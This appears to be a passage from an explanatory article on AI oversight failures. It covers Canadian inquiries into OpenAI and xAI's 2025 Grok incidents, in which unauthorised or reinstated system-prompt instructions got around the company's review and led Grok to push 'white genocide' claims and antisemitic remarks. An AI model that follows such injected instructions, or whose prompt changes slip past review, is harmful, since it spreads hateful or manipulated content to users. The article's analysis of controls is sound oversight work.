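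The Canadian inquiries may have trouble finding out what happened inside OpenAI. The chief coroner can't compel the American company to take part in the inquest, according to CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge* (2026), though he expects most businesses to cooperate. The privacy commissioner has an order for documents, but The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked British Columbia's Supreme Court to review it.

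### Grok's instructions and the review that someone bypassed

At OpenAI, employees needed their leaders' approval to act, while the problem at xAI was that someone could act without approval. xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers users' posts on the social network X and, like other chatbots, follows a system prompt. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects.

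In a statement on X the next day, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, instructing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. This broke the company's internal policies. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but said that someone had circumvented it. The statement didn't name the person or explain how this was possible.

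A similar change had occurred in February 2025. After users found that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had altered the prompt without asking anyone. A review step that one employee can skip relies on employees choosing to follow it, and xAI had about three months to fix this before the May incident.

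After that incident, xAI promised three things:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts, so that outsiders could see changes.
- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.
- It would have a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that its software missed.

In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks. xAI said that an update to the code that feeds Grok had brought back old instructions. These told Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The update was made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and was active for 16 hours.

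xAI didn't describe this change as unauthorised, so a check on who may edit the prompt might have done nothing to stop it. Publishing the prompt is also of limited use if other code can add instructions that the published version doesn't contain. The May promises dealt mostly with the way the previous failure had happened. A broader control would inspect the complete text just before it reaches the model, whichever program or employee had put it together. The furniture retailer could do the same with its chatbot by comparing that text with an approved version after every release.

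The third promise should have helped whatever the cause. xAI said it noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July, and the 16 hours that began at 11 p.m. the night before ended at about 3 p.m. So at least three hours passed between noticing the problem and stopping it, although the posts were public and switching off the replies didn't require knowing the cause. xAI hasn't said when the team on duty first saw the posts, or whether anyone on it had the authority to turn Grok off. Companies can take far longer to recognise a problem. According to OpenAI's account of a 2026 incident in its agent testing, people had noticed warnings weeks before the company fully recognised the problem.
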